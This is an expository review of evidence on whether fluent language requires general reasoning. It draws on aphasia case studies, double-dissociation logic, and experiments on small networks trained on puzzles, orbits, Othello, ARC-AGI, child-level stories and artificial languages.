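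Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that language is largely separate from other kinds of thinking. To find a person's *language network*, researchers look for areas that respond more when the person reads sentences than when they read lists of made-up words. These areas lie mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Ivanova and colleagues cite earlier studies in which these areas responded to speech, writing and signing but not to mental arithmetic, music or computer programming. They also cite patients with severe aphasia who can still solve logical problems. But when they scanned 21 healthy people judging the drawings, the language network did respond, though less than it did to sentences. S.A. and P.R. could do this task with most of their language network gone, so activity in a scan does not show that a task depends on the active area.

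Studies of larger groups of patients show a less clear separation between language and reasoning. Gainotti (2021), in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, reviews decades of studies in which people with aphasia did badly on some tasks without words, such as colouring a drawing of an object in its usual colour. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, gave 81 stroke patients a card-sorting task in which the examiner changes the rule without warning and says only whether each move is correct. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of 6 sorts, compared with 4.4 for stroke patients without aphasia. Patients who had more trouble understanding speech also tended to do worse at sorting (a correlation of 0.46). An earlier study by the same group found that aphasia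 lowered scores on Raven's matrices most on problems that depended on relations between several features, and less on those that only required continuing a visual pattern.

Another comparison by Baldo and colleagues is less convincing. Sixty patients arranged pictures into a story, which takes reasoning, and spotted what was missing from a drawing, which takes less. After adjustment for age, education and the size of the brain injury, patients with aphasia scored significantly lower than the others only on the story task. But more of the patients with aphasia scored in the clinically impaired range on the missing-part task (19%) than on the story task (14%). Their injuries were also about four times as large as those of the other patients, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that difference.

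Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She later learned many words but very little grammar. On the coloured matrices, she solved every item that involved continuing a pattern but only 20% of those that needed relational reasoning. She had never been to school, which could explain part of the difference, although her parents had little schooling and scored in the normal range.

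S.A.'s perfect score on the coloured matrices, which include the relational items, shows that an adult can reason about relations with almost no grammar. The group results concern how people usually reason. Healthy people often do worse on reasoning tasks while repeating nonsense syllables, and tapping a rhythm impairs them much less, which suggests that many of them talk themselves through the problem. Language therefore seems to help adults reason, but they can reason without it. S.A.'s case doesn't show whether people need language to *learn* to reason, because he had spoken normally until his mid-forties. Chelsea had not, so her case is more relevant to learning, but it is a single case.

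### What a double dissociation proves

A patient who passes one test and fails another shows a *dissociation*. This alone is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, since the failed test may just be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the usual form, in which one injury impairs the first function and spares the second, while a different injury does the reverse.

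S.A. and Christopher make a rough example, although they took different versions of the tests. S.A. did far better on Raven's matrices, where Christopher scored in the bottom 5% at age 14, but Christopher did far better at matching sentences to pictures. Suppose both scores depended only on one general ability, and more of it never lowered either score. S.A.'s better matrices score would mean he had more of the ability, so he should have done at least as well as Christopher with sentences. He did much worse, so the scores can't both depend on a single ability alone. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a general version of this argument.

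The argument rules out a single source for both abilities but does not establish two separate systems. Understanding sentences might take mostly memory and some attention, while solving puzzles might take mostly attention and some memory. A patient with poor memory would then do worse at sentences than at puzzles, and a patient with poor attention would do the reverse, even though both tasks use both memory and attention. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reports a computer model of memory that reproduced a double dissociation between words and spatial positions without a separate store for each. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) likewise points to a large literature in which networks with no separable components show double dissociations.

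Evidence for a double dissociation also has to come from a fair comparison of the two groups. For years researchers cited Williams syndrome and *specific language impairment*, a condition in which children have poor language despite a normal IQ, as a double dissociation, but they had compared each group with a different set of children. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* (Dąbrowska, 2015) describes a study that gave both groups the same tests. The language-impaired children did much better on the nonverbal tests, as expected, but the groups did not differ on language, so the study found only half of the double dissociation.

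Even a sound double dissociation in adults doesn't show that they learned the two abilities separately. A child could learn multiplication by reciting tables aloud and, decades later, still be able to multiply after losing speech to a stroke. Learning can also produce specialised brain systems. Bates gives the example of newborn babies, who are drawn to anything with two circles side by side. That preference makes them look at faces a great deal, and the practice may eventually produce a brain system that specialises in faces. Dąbrowska makes the same point about language, and notes that most children whose language areas are damaged before they start to talk still learn to converse normally, because other areas take over.

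### From patients to models

These cases support the conclusion that good grammar and good reasoning can exist separately in a machine, but they don't show that any particular model has one without the other. A model learns by a different procedure and from far more text than any child hears, so it may not separate the two as an adult brain does. The cases also don't show the minimum general ability that fluent language requires. Everyone described here with good language and a low IQ had at least the general ability of a small child, and a language model might need less than that or more.

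Researchers can look for the same crossing pattern in a model by switching off different parts of it, and some have searched models for a counterpart of the human language network. They can also save copies of a model throughout its training and test grammar and reasoning in each, which is impossible with patients. If grammar improved for a long stretch while reasoning stayed flat, that would be direct evidence that the model had learned grammar without learning to reason, at least up to that point.

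## Small networks trained on one task

A researcher who trains a small network from scratch knows every example it has seen, whereas nobody can choose what a patient learned before an illness. If the task is a game or a law of physics, the researcher also knows the true rules, and can tell exactly which test questions are unfamiliar and what fully understanding the task would involve.

### A network that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

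The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four tray with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes training a small language model only on this puzzle. Each training example was a solution written in an artificial language of 17 symbols, with one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark the end. The first 16 symbols in each example give the starting board, and each symbol after that names the next tile to move, until the full stop.

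An ordinary computer program, the teacher, solved a million random boards. The network learned to predict each symbol of these solutions from the ones before it. Before training, most of its moves were physically impossible. After training, Bhatia gave it 3,000 random boards that were not in the training data. It matched the teacher's solution move for move on 2,996 of them, solved two others by a different route, and failed the last two. Matching every move is a demanding standard because solutions can be long; one took 88 moves.

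The network could not have done this from memory. The tiles and the empty square can be arranged in 16! ways, and sliding can reach half of these from the solved board, or about 10.5 trillion boards. The million training boards are about one ten-millionth of that total. Even if Bhatia had picked the 3,000 test boards without checking them against the training data, the chance that any of them appeared there would have been about 1 in 3,500.

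Then Bhatia gave the network a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. On a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop, it also played a few moves and lost. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

The same count of boards explains the failure. Boards at or near the solution are the easiest for a person, but they were among the most unfamiliar to the network. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably contain none. The solved board and the two boards one move away from it are 3 out of more than ten trillion, and the chance that the training data included any of them as a starting board was about 1 in 3.5 million.

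Yet every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from solved, so the network had practised the final move a million times. In those cases, the board was not written out but was implied by a starting board and a long list of moves. A network that worked out where the tiles were, and chose its move from that alone, would make the same move whether the board was written out or implied. This network did not, so its choice must also depend on something else, perhaps the number of moves made so far.

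Imitation of a demonstrator fits best of the six explanations of a skill. The network reproduces its teacher almost perfectly on the kind of board the teacher demonstrated, including trillions of boards that were not in its training data, but makes mistakes on other kinds. Training on more easy boards might well remove this particular fault, but it would do so by adding the missing demonstrations. Bhatia notes that the network fails in the opposite direction from human learners, who master easy boards first. An examiner would have concluded that the network had mastered the game after testing only random boards, or that it could not play at all after starting with easy ones, as teachers do with children.

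### From orbits to forces

A network can also do well across its whole task and still be unable to use what it learned for a closely related one. Planetary motion is a good test case because human scientists learned to predict it before they could explain it. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to many problems besides orbits.

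Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. That would be an example of a *world model*, an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data, which a network can use for tasks other than the one it trained on. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals. This gave 20 billion tokens of training data. They used it to train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each next position. On solar systems it had not seen, the predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions match the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

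Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance between the bodies. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple program that copies the answers of the nearest known cases, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

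A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network can't work out the force on the planet from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by including two true forces from each test system in the tuning data, so the network only had to account for the changing distance. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses affect the motion more. Its predictions implied another wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

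The five strange formulas are good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it contained five laws of its own. If a network's answers are simply inaccurate, the search will still fit some odd formula to the errors, and probably a different one each time.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the examples. A learner with the right world model should fill gaps in the examples in a way that agrees with that model. The probe gives a trained network many small new tasks and checks how it fills the gaps.

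Suppose a network has learned to predict the moves of a walker in a corridor of three squares. The walker starts on square 1 and can go right (R), go left (L) or stay (S). The walker's square is the state. The sequences RS and RRL both end on square 2, while RR ends on square 3. A researcher colours each square red or blue at random, gives the network the colour of the final square for a few sequences, and tests whether it can predict the colour for others. The researcher repeats this many times, each time with new random colours and a fresh copy of the network.

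The probe has two measures. *Respecting states* is the probability that the network gives the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same state. RS and RRL should get the same colour as each other in every repetition. *Distinguishing states* is the probability that it gives different answers to two sequences that lead to different states. RS and RR should get different colours in about half the repetitions, since the colours are random. If they always get the same colour, the network is treating squares 2 and 3 as one place. Both measures are necessary, because a network that always answered "red" would respect states perfectly but distinguish none of them. Vafa and colleagues rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

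Vafa and colleagues ran this experiment with corridors of two to five squares. In the longest corridor, the transformer's top-rated move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better in shorter corridors. In the orbit experiment, where states vary continuously, they used a graded version of the probe. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

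### Othello and taxi routes

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game has become a standard test for world models because the legal moves depend on the state of the board, which a written list of moves does not show. Researchers have trained networks on such lists and looked for a representation of the board inside the networks. Vafa and colleagues cite conflicting results. Nanda and colleagues found that their success in reading the board from a network's internal activity depended on whether they described the discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move. Another group examined an Othello network and concluded that it used a "bag of heuristics".

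Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks on 20 million Othello games. The transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, but when it then learned small tasks, it scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 when it learned the same tasks from scratch. By this measure, the Othello training had not given the network any tendency to base what it learned on the state of the board.

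The same networks did much better when Vafa and colleagues tested them on new questions about the board. One question was whether black or white had more discs. After tuning, the transformer trained on games answered correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one not trained on games. On whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. So the network had learned something about the board that was useful for other tasks, which a mechanism that only produced legal moves could not explain.

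A further experiment suggests how both results can be true. When Vafa and colleagues tuned one of their networks to reproduce the full board, it made mistakes, but its incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the real ones. In the probe, too, the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. They seemed to track enough of the board to find the legal moves. That information is also a good start on counting discs, but it isn't a complete record of the game. Whether a network has a world model therefore needn't be a yes-or-no question.

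*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) reported a similar gap in networks trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but they handled detours badly. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets that do not exist.

### How the set-up decides what a network learns

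The orbit network might have failed because transformers cannot discover laws of force, or because of how its makers set it up. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility by changing three things about the setup.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the trained network represented coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. To an untrained network, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones, so it has to learn the geometry of space from the data. The trained network had learned this geometry only roughly. The best simple reading of its tokens matched the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space cannot accurately calculate the distances that determine gravity.

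More data helps, but the amount needed grows faster than the number of bins. In trials on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map followed 1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

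Using ordinary numbers caused a new problem. The network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions, so small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network had to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs.

Even then the network did not learn Newton's mechanics until they limited how far back it could look. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

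r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a(t) is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The last two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided that the network can work out the acceleration. A network that sees 100 past positions has an alternative. It can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

Liu and colleagues looked for both methods by measuring how well a linear formula could recover each quantity from the network's internal activity. The table gives the R² for each quantity.

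| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn to calculate gravitational force from positions alone, and that the earlier failure came at least partly from the set-up. It does not show that the new network would pass the test the old one failed. Liu and colleagues used simpler data, in which a single planet orbits a fixed sun that always has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position. They also did not tune the network on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues point out that a quantity can be readable inside a network that doesn't use it when learning something else.

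The fix also required knowledge of physics, because someone has to know that two positions are enough before deciding to hide the rest. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, the developer built in that knowledge, so it does not count towards the network's intelligence. The network that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a long curve is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour the ellipse, even though the force law is much more useful for other problems.

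### Tiny networks on a test of general ability

Othello and orbits are narrow tasks, but Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to measure the ability to solve new problems. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, with the same hidden rule turning one grid into the other in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so stored answers should be of little use.

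*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million weights and no training on language. It scored 44.6% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, compared with 15.8% for DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, and 37.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best general-purpose models were already ahead of it, with xAI's Grok 4 scoring 66.7%. The paper won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

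The network stores its current answer and a set of working notes as numbers. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the notes to update the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate copy for each type of puzzle. One version of the network solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus but none of the mazes in another test. A version with a different internal design solved 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes.

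The way the network handles a new ARC puzzle matters more for judging how general it is. A person reads the example grids and works out the rule on the spot. The tiny network trains in advance on the examples from the test puzzles, with only the final answers hidden. It also learns a separate label for each puzzle, a list of 512 numbers that it receives along with the grid. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a public copy of the network that scored 40%. Replacing the correct labels with a blank or random one reduced the score to zero, although the grids were unchanged.

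Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label may act as a key that retrieves a small program for that puzzle, which the rest of the network then runs. They did not look inside the network to check. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that the figure of 7 million weights leaves out the labels, so if Roye-Azar and colleagues are right, it understates what the system has learned. Jolicoeur-Martineau made up to 1,000 versions of each puzzle, using changes such as rotation and recolouring, and gave each version a label. With 960 puzzles and 512 numbers per label, the labels could come to about 490 million numbers, or 70 times the number of weights in the network.

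Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that much of the score came from voting. The network answers 1,000 versions of each test puzzle and gives the most common answer as its final one. With one attempt at each original puzzle, it scored 29.25%. The repeated revisions contributed much less, since the network had already reached 38.25% after the first one.

Other systems have since matched or passed it.

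| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vakde's small transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Glass and colleagues' simplified network, 2026 | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network, 2026 | 59.5% | 11.7% |

Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained an ordinary transformer, without repeated revision, from scratch in an hour and a half. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged the answer and the notes into one. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, enlarged the network to 13.6 million weights and made its training more stable. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report that a program with no neural network scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The program searches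 for short programs that reproduce the examples, using some basic concepts that its makers supplied.

None of these systems memorised the answers, and learning hundreds of different rules from so few examples is an achievement. Vakde regards the benchmark as a test of this kind of efficiency. But the systems can only solve grid puzzles, and the neural networks among them need training on a puzzle's examples before they can attempt it. A middling score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of general competence unless the tester knows how the system reached it. It would be much better evidence if a model solved a puzzle just by reading the examples, without ever having trained on them.

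Shakhvalieva and colleagues used arithmetic puzzles to test how far the skill of such networks extends. The network receives some numbers and a total and has to supply the missing operations. In (8 ? 5) ? 3 = 39, for example, the answers are plus and times. Training used totals up to 101. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 98.8% of new puzzles in that range, but only 36.2% of those with totals from 102 to 201. Higher totals may be somewhat harder to reach, but the rules of arithmetic are the same. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' own larger network solved 96.3% and 71.2%, respectively.

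### What toy networks can show about large ones

The 15-puzzle network is a counterexample to the rule that anyone who can solve almost every random case of a problem can also solve its easiest cases. The orbit network is a counterexample to the rule that near-perfect prediction requires a grasp of the underlying law. People judge one another partly by these rules, but an examiner who applies them to a large model needs some further reason to think they hold there.

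The small networks were each trained on one task, so they do not show that large models, which train on many kinds of task at once, fail in the same way. Training on many tasks may favor an ability that helps with hundreds of them over a shortcut that works for only one. Large models' training text also includes easy cases, explanations and physics textbooks, whereas the orbit network was trained only on positions.

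Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force experiment on three large models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of those positions, then asked for the missing values. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun but not that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas they implied were simpler than the orbit network's but still wrong. The models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so the difficulty was in recognising where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have overtaken these three, so the result is at most a hint about large models.

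Small experiments are also sensitive to technical choices. Training adjusts a network's weights by tracing its error back through the steps of its calculation, and developers often include only some of those steps. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained the same network on the same arithmetic data and varied only which steps they included. With one choice, the network scored 99.6% on familiar totals and 17.9% on higher ones. With another, it scored 96.3% and 71.2%. Choosing by the scores on familiar totals would have meant picking the version that generalised far worse. Glass and colleagues found a similar pattern with Sudoku, where one version of their network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55% of new ones. When they made the network average its internal state over many steps, it solved 95.6% of the training puzzles and 91.2% of new ones.

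A failure in one small network is therefore weak evidence about what networks of that type can learn, as Liu and colleagues showed for orbits. The testing methods carry over to large models better than the results do. An examiner can include cases that are easy for people but rare in the training data, ask a second question that depends on the same facts, and compare models that score equally well on familiar material. Language is harder to study this way than a sliding puzzle because it has no complete list of rules and no countable set of positions. Researchers can still control how much text they train a small model on and what that text contains.

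## Models trained on small amounts of language

A model trained on much of the internet learns English together with history, chemistry and computer code, so its fluency is hard to separate from its other knowledge. Researchers have trained small models on text that contains little of that knowledge, to find out how much of a language a network can learn while learning little else.

### Stories in a child's vocabulary

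In early 2023, models with about 125 million weights, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English was too hard for small networks or whether their training text covered too many subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old knows. Each request included a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, so that the stories would vary. The collection contains 2 million stories, according to *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025).

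Eldan and Li trained models with about 1 million to 80 million weights on these stories, and all but the smallest could write fluent stories several paragraphs long. Given "Alice was so tired when she got back home so she went", a model with 2.5 million weights continued "to bed", while the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, continued "outside". In another story, Lily likes cats and dogs, but her mother refuses to let her have a dog. The model with 2.5 million weights had Lily ask for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat. The smallest model failed to follow the story it was given. When a girl was stuck at the top of a wall and a park ranger called out to her, it had the girl offer to help, and the two went off to have fun in the park.

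Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade ten continuations of each of about 50 story openings. The table shows marks out of ten for models with eight layers. A wider model uses more numbers to represent each token. The figures in brackets are the same marks rescaled so that the lowest-scoring model gets 0 and GPT-4 gets 1.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 6.14 (0.41) | 4.45 (0.27) | 4.68 (0.33) |
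| Width 128 | 7.23 (0.66) | 7.10 (0.62) | 5.97 (0.57) |
| Width 256 | 7.72 (0.77) | 8.02 (0.75) | 6.54 (0.68) |
| Width 768 | 8.62 (0.97) | 9.34 (0.92) | 7.02 (0.77) |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights | 6.43 (0.48) | 6.04 (0.48) | 4.30 (0.26) |

Eldan and Li conclude that fairly small models can master grammar, while consistency and creativity emerge only in larger ones. A 6 for grammar may not represent the same level of ability as a 6 for consistency, so the rescaled marks give a fairer comparison. On the rescaled marks, the narrowest model does clearly better on grammar than on consistency, which fits their conclusion. From width 128 upwards, though, consistency is only slightly behind grammar, and creativity is further behind. Grammar also levelled off earlier in training, but all three marks rose as the models got better at predicting text. Eldan and Li do not describe any stage at which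 a model had learned only grammar.

The comparison with GPT-2 favours the small models, because the test used the kind of story they trained on, while GPT-2 trained on web text. The small models also trained on a great deal of text. Even at 100 words each, 2 million stories would contain 200 million words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million by the age of five. Eldan and Li instead reduced the range of subjects. Their models learned some grammar, some facts and some reasoning, all limited to a small child's world, so they are not an example of language without thought.

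*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, by Li, Bubeck and colleagues, describes two successors that also learned from text written by larger models. Phi-1, with 1.3 billion weights, wrote Python programs almost as well as the best models of its time, and phi-1.5 applied the approach to common-sense reasoning. Other researchers use the stories to train models small enough for their inner workings to be studied, although *Self-Ablating Transformers* cautions that such simple text limits how complex the learned behaviour can be.

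### Grammar without direct examples

Children learn some grammatical patterns even though they hear almost no sentences that demonstrate them. Noam Chomsky and other linguists have concluded from this that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, an argument called the *poverty of the stimulus*. If a network, which has no such inborn knowledge, learned the same patterns from as little text, inborn grammar would not be the only possible explanation.

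In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of them transcribed speech. Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 to 60 million. The researchers tested four grammatical patterns. They removed sentences that directly demonstrated two of them, questions and reflexives, from the training data, and found no such sentences for the other two.

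One test item uses the statement "The man who did read the book will leave." To turn it into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front, because "will" belongs to the main clause:

- Will the man who did read the book leave?
- Did the man who read the book will leave?

A learner would produce the second, ungrammatical version by moving whichever auxiliary verb comes first. Simple questions cannot show which rule is right, because a sentence like "The man will leave" has only one auxiliary to move. The learner needs a question whose subject contains its own clause, and Yang and colleagues had removed all such questions they could detect, about 0.2% of sentences. The two versions contain the same nine words, so a model cannot choose between them by word frequency alone. The model passes if it assigns the first version a higher probability, which would happen 50% of the time by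 guessing.

The other patterns work in the same way. *Islands* are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be linked to, so "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not. A reflexive such as "herself" must refer to the right noun, which is "the girl" in "The boy said the girl likes herself." People say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

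| Pattern | Transformer, 10 million words | LSTM, 10 million | 5-gram, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 53.8 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 74.7 | 58.3 | 72.2 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 65.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 65.3 | 77.4 | 84.9 |

Trained on only 10 million words, the transformers scored significantly above chance on all four patterns. LSTMs did no better than guessing on reflexives, and the 5-gram models, which only count runs of up to five words, did worse than guessing.

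But the 5-gram model beat the transformer on questions and matched it on "wanna". The 5-gram model cannot represent a main clause, so it must have used local clues, and the transformer may have done the same. The transformer's 55.7% on questions is therefore poor evidence that it learned the rule. A transformer trained on more text, 100 million words with the direct examples left in, scored lower, at 51.9%.

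The results for reflexives look better, but the models might just be matching each reflexive to the nearest noun. With 50 million words, the transformers scored 79.9% on sentences like the one about the boy and the girl, where "herself" matches the nearest noun. They scored 50.3% on a harder set, in which half the templates put a misleading noun nearest, as in "The girl said that the man who helped the woman blamed himself." A model using this heuristic would do well on the first set and get about half of the second right.

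Children eventually do better than the networks. In earlier studies, children's accuracy on reflexives rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six, while the transformer reached only 73.1% after training on 100 million words. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough. Yang and colleagues also tried three changes meant to make the networks learn more as people do, such as training them first on nested brackets. These changes improved grammar in general but had no consistent effect on the four patterns. Training on far more text helped with some of the patterns. GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on questions, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of item.

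A model trained on a small amount of text can do nearly as well as people on tests of more ordinary grammar. Mahowald and colleagues cite one that learned from about as many words as a child might hear and scored 86% on BLiMP, compared with 89% for people. BLiMP is a set of sentence pairs such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over".

Critics of all these tests object that a model may just be choosing the more likely sentence, since ungrammatical sentences are rare. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, examined the internal activity of 25 models instead of the probabilities they assign to sentences. They averaged the activity for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, then used the difference to classify new sentences. This worked across many kinds of grammatical error and, to some extent,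 across languages. Neither the plausibility nor the factual truth of the sentences could fully explain the results. This addresses much of the objection for models trained on large amounts of text, but Li and Kim did not test models trained on only as much language as a child encounters.

### Rules that hold only up to a point

Artificial languages make it easier to see whether a network has learned a rule, because the researcher knows the rule exactly. In the language AnBn, every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in ab, aabb and aaabbb. Producing these strings correctly at any length requires counting.

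McCoy and Griffiths (2025) first trained an LSTM on thousands of small artificial languages so that it would start with weights suited to learning new ones quickly. It then seemed to learn about as well as a program that searches explicitly for simple rules. Tarshish and colleagues (2026) retested one of these networks in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*. They used the language AnBn, in which each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 a's, the network got a perfect score on the 25 most common strings. It ended strings at the right point when they had up to 38 a's, but stopped too early on longer ones, and the error grew with length. The rule-searching program had learned the correct rule and would be right at any length.

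The usual score didn't reveal the failure because long strings are so rare in this language. Strings with up to 25 a's make up more than 99.99% of it, so a network can get nearly every string right without learning to count. The network had done more than memorise strings, since it got to more than twice the longest length in its training data. More data hardly helped, since the limit was 45 even with 100,000 strings. LSTMs can count exactly, so the failure came from the solution that training found. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it also got worse at predicting new strings in all 56 artificial languages they tried.

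In a related argument from 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They called this property *systematicity*. A system that builds sentences from separate symbols has it automatically, because the same symbols can be combined in either order, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to have it.

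Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that they had met this challenge. They trained a transformer on many small languages in which some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. The operation "thrice" repeats a disc three times, "surround" puts the first disc on both sides of the second, and "after" swaps the order of the groups on either side of it. The network reads a few examples from a new language and then interprets a new phrase.

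In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas tested the best version of this network on further phrases. When the examples showed blue only on its own, the network could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice". But when they changed the first word to "red", it gave the correct answer (blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red) in only 46% of trials. In another 24%, its answer fitted a different but defensible grouping of the words. Shuffling the examples raised the share of correct answers to 64%. Accuracy also depended on which colour the examples showed only on its own, and was lowest for yellow, although the colours are interchangeable. The network interpreted 51 of 100 random phrases correctly with every assignment of words and colours, and 25 with none.

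It also failed when the rules changed slightly. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn an operation that repeated a disc nine times, or even one that left a single disc as it was. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without any operations that produced four discs, it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times either. They expect people would learn these operations easily, but nobody has tested people on these items. The network was trained only on this kind of task, so its failures are better evidence about Lake and Baroni's method than about large language models.

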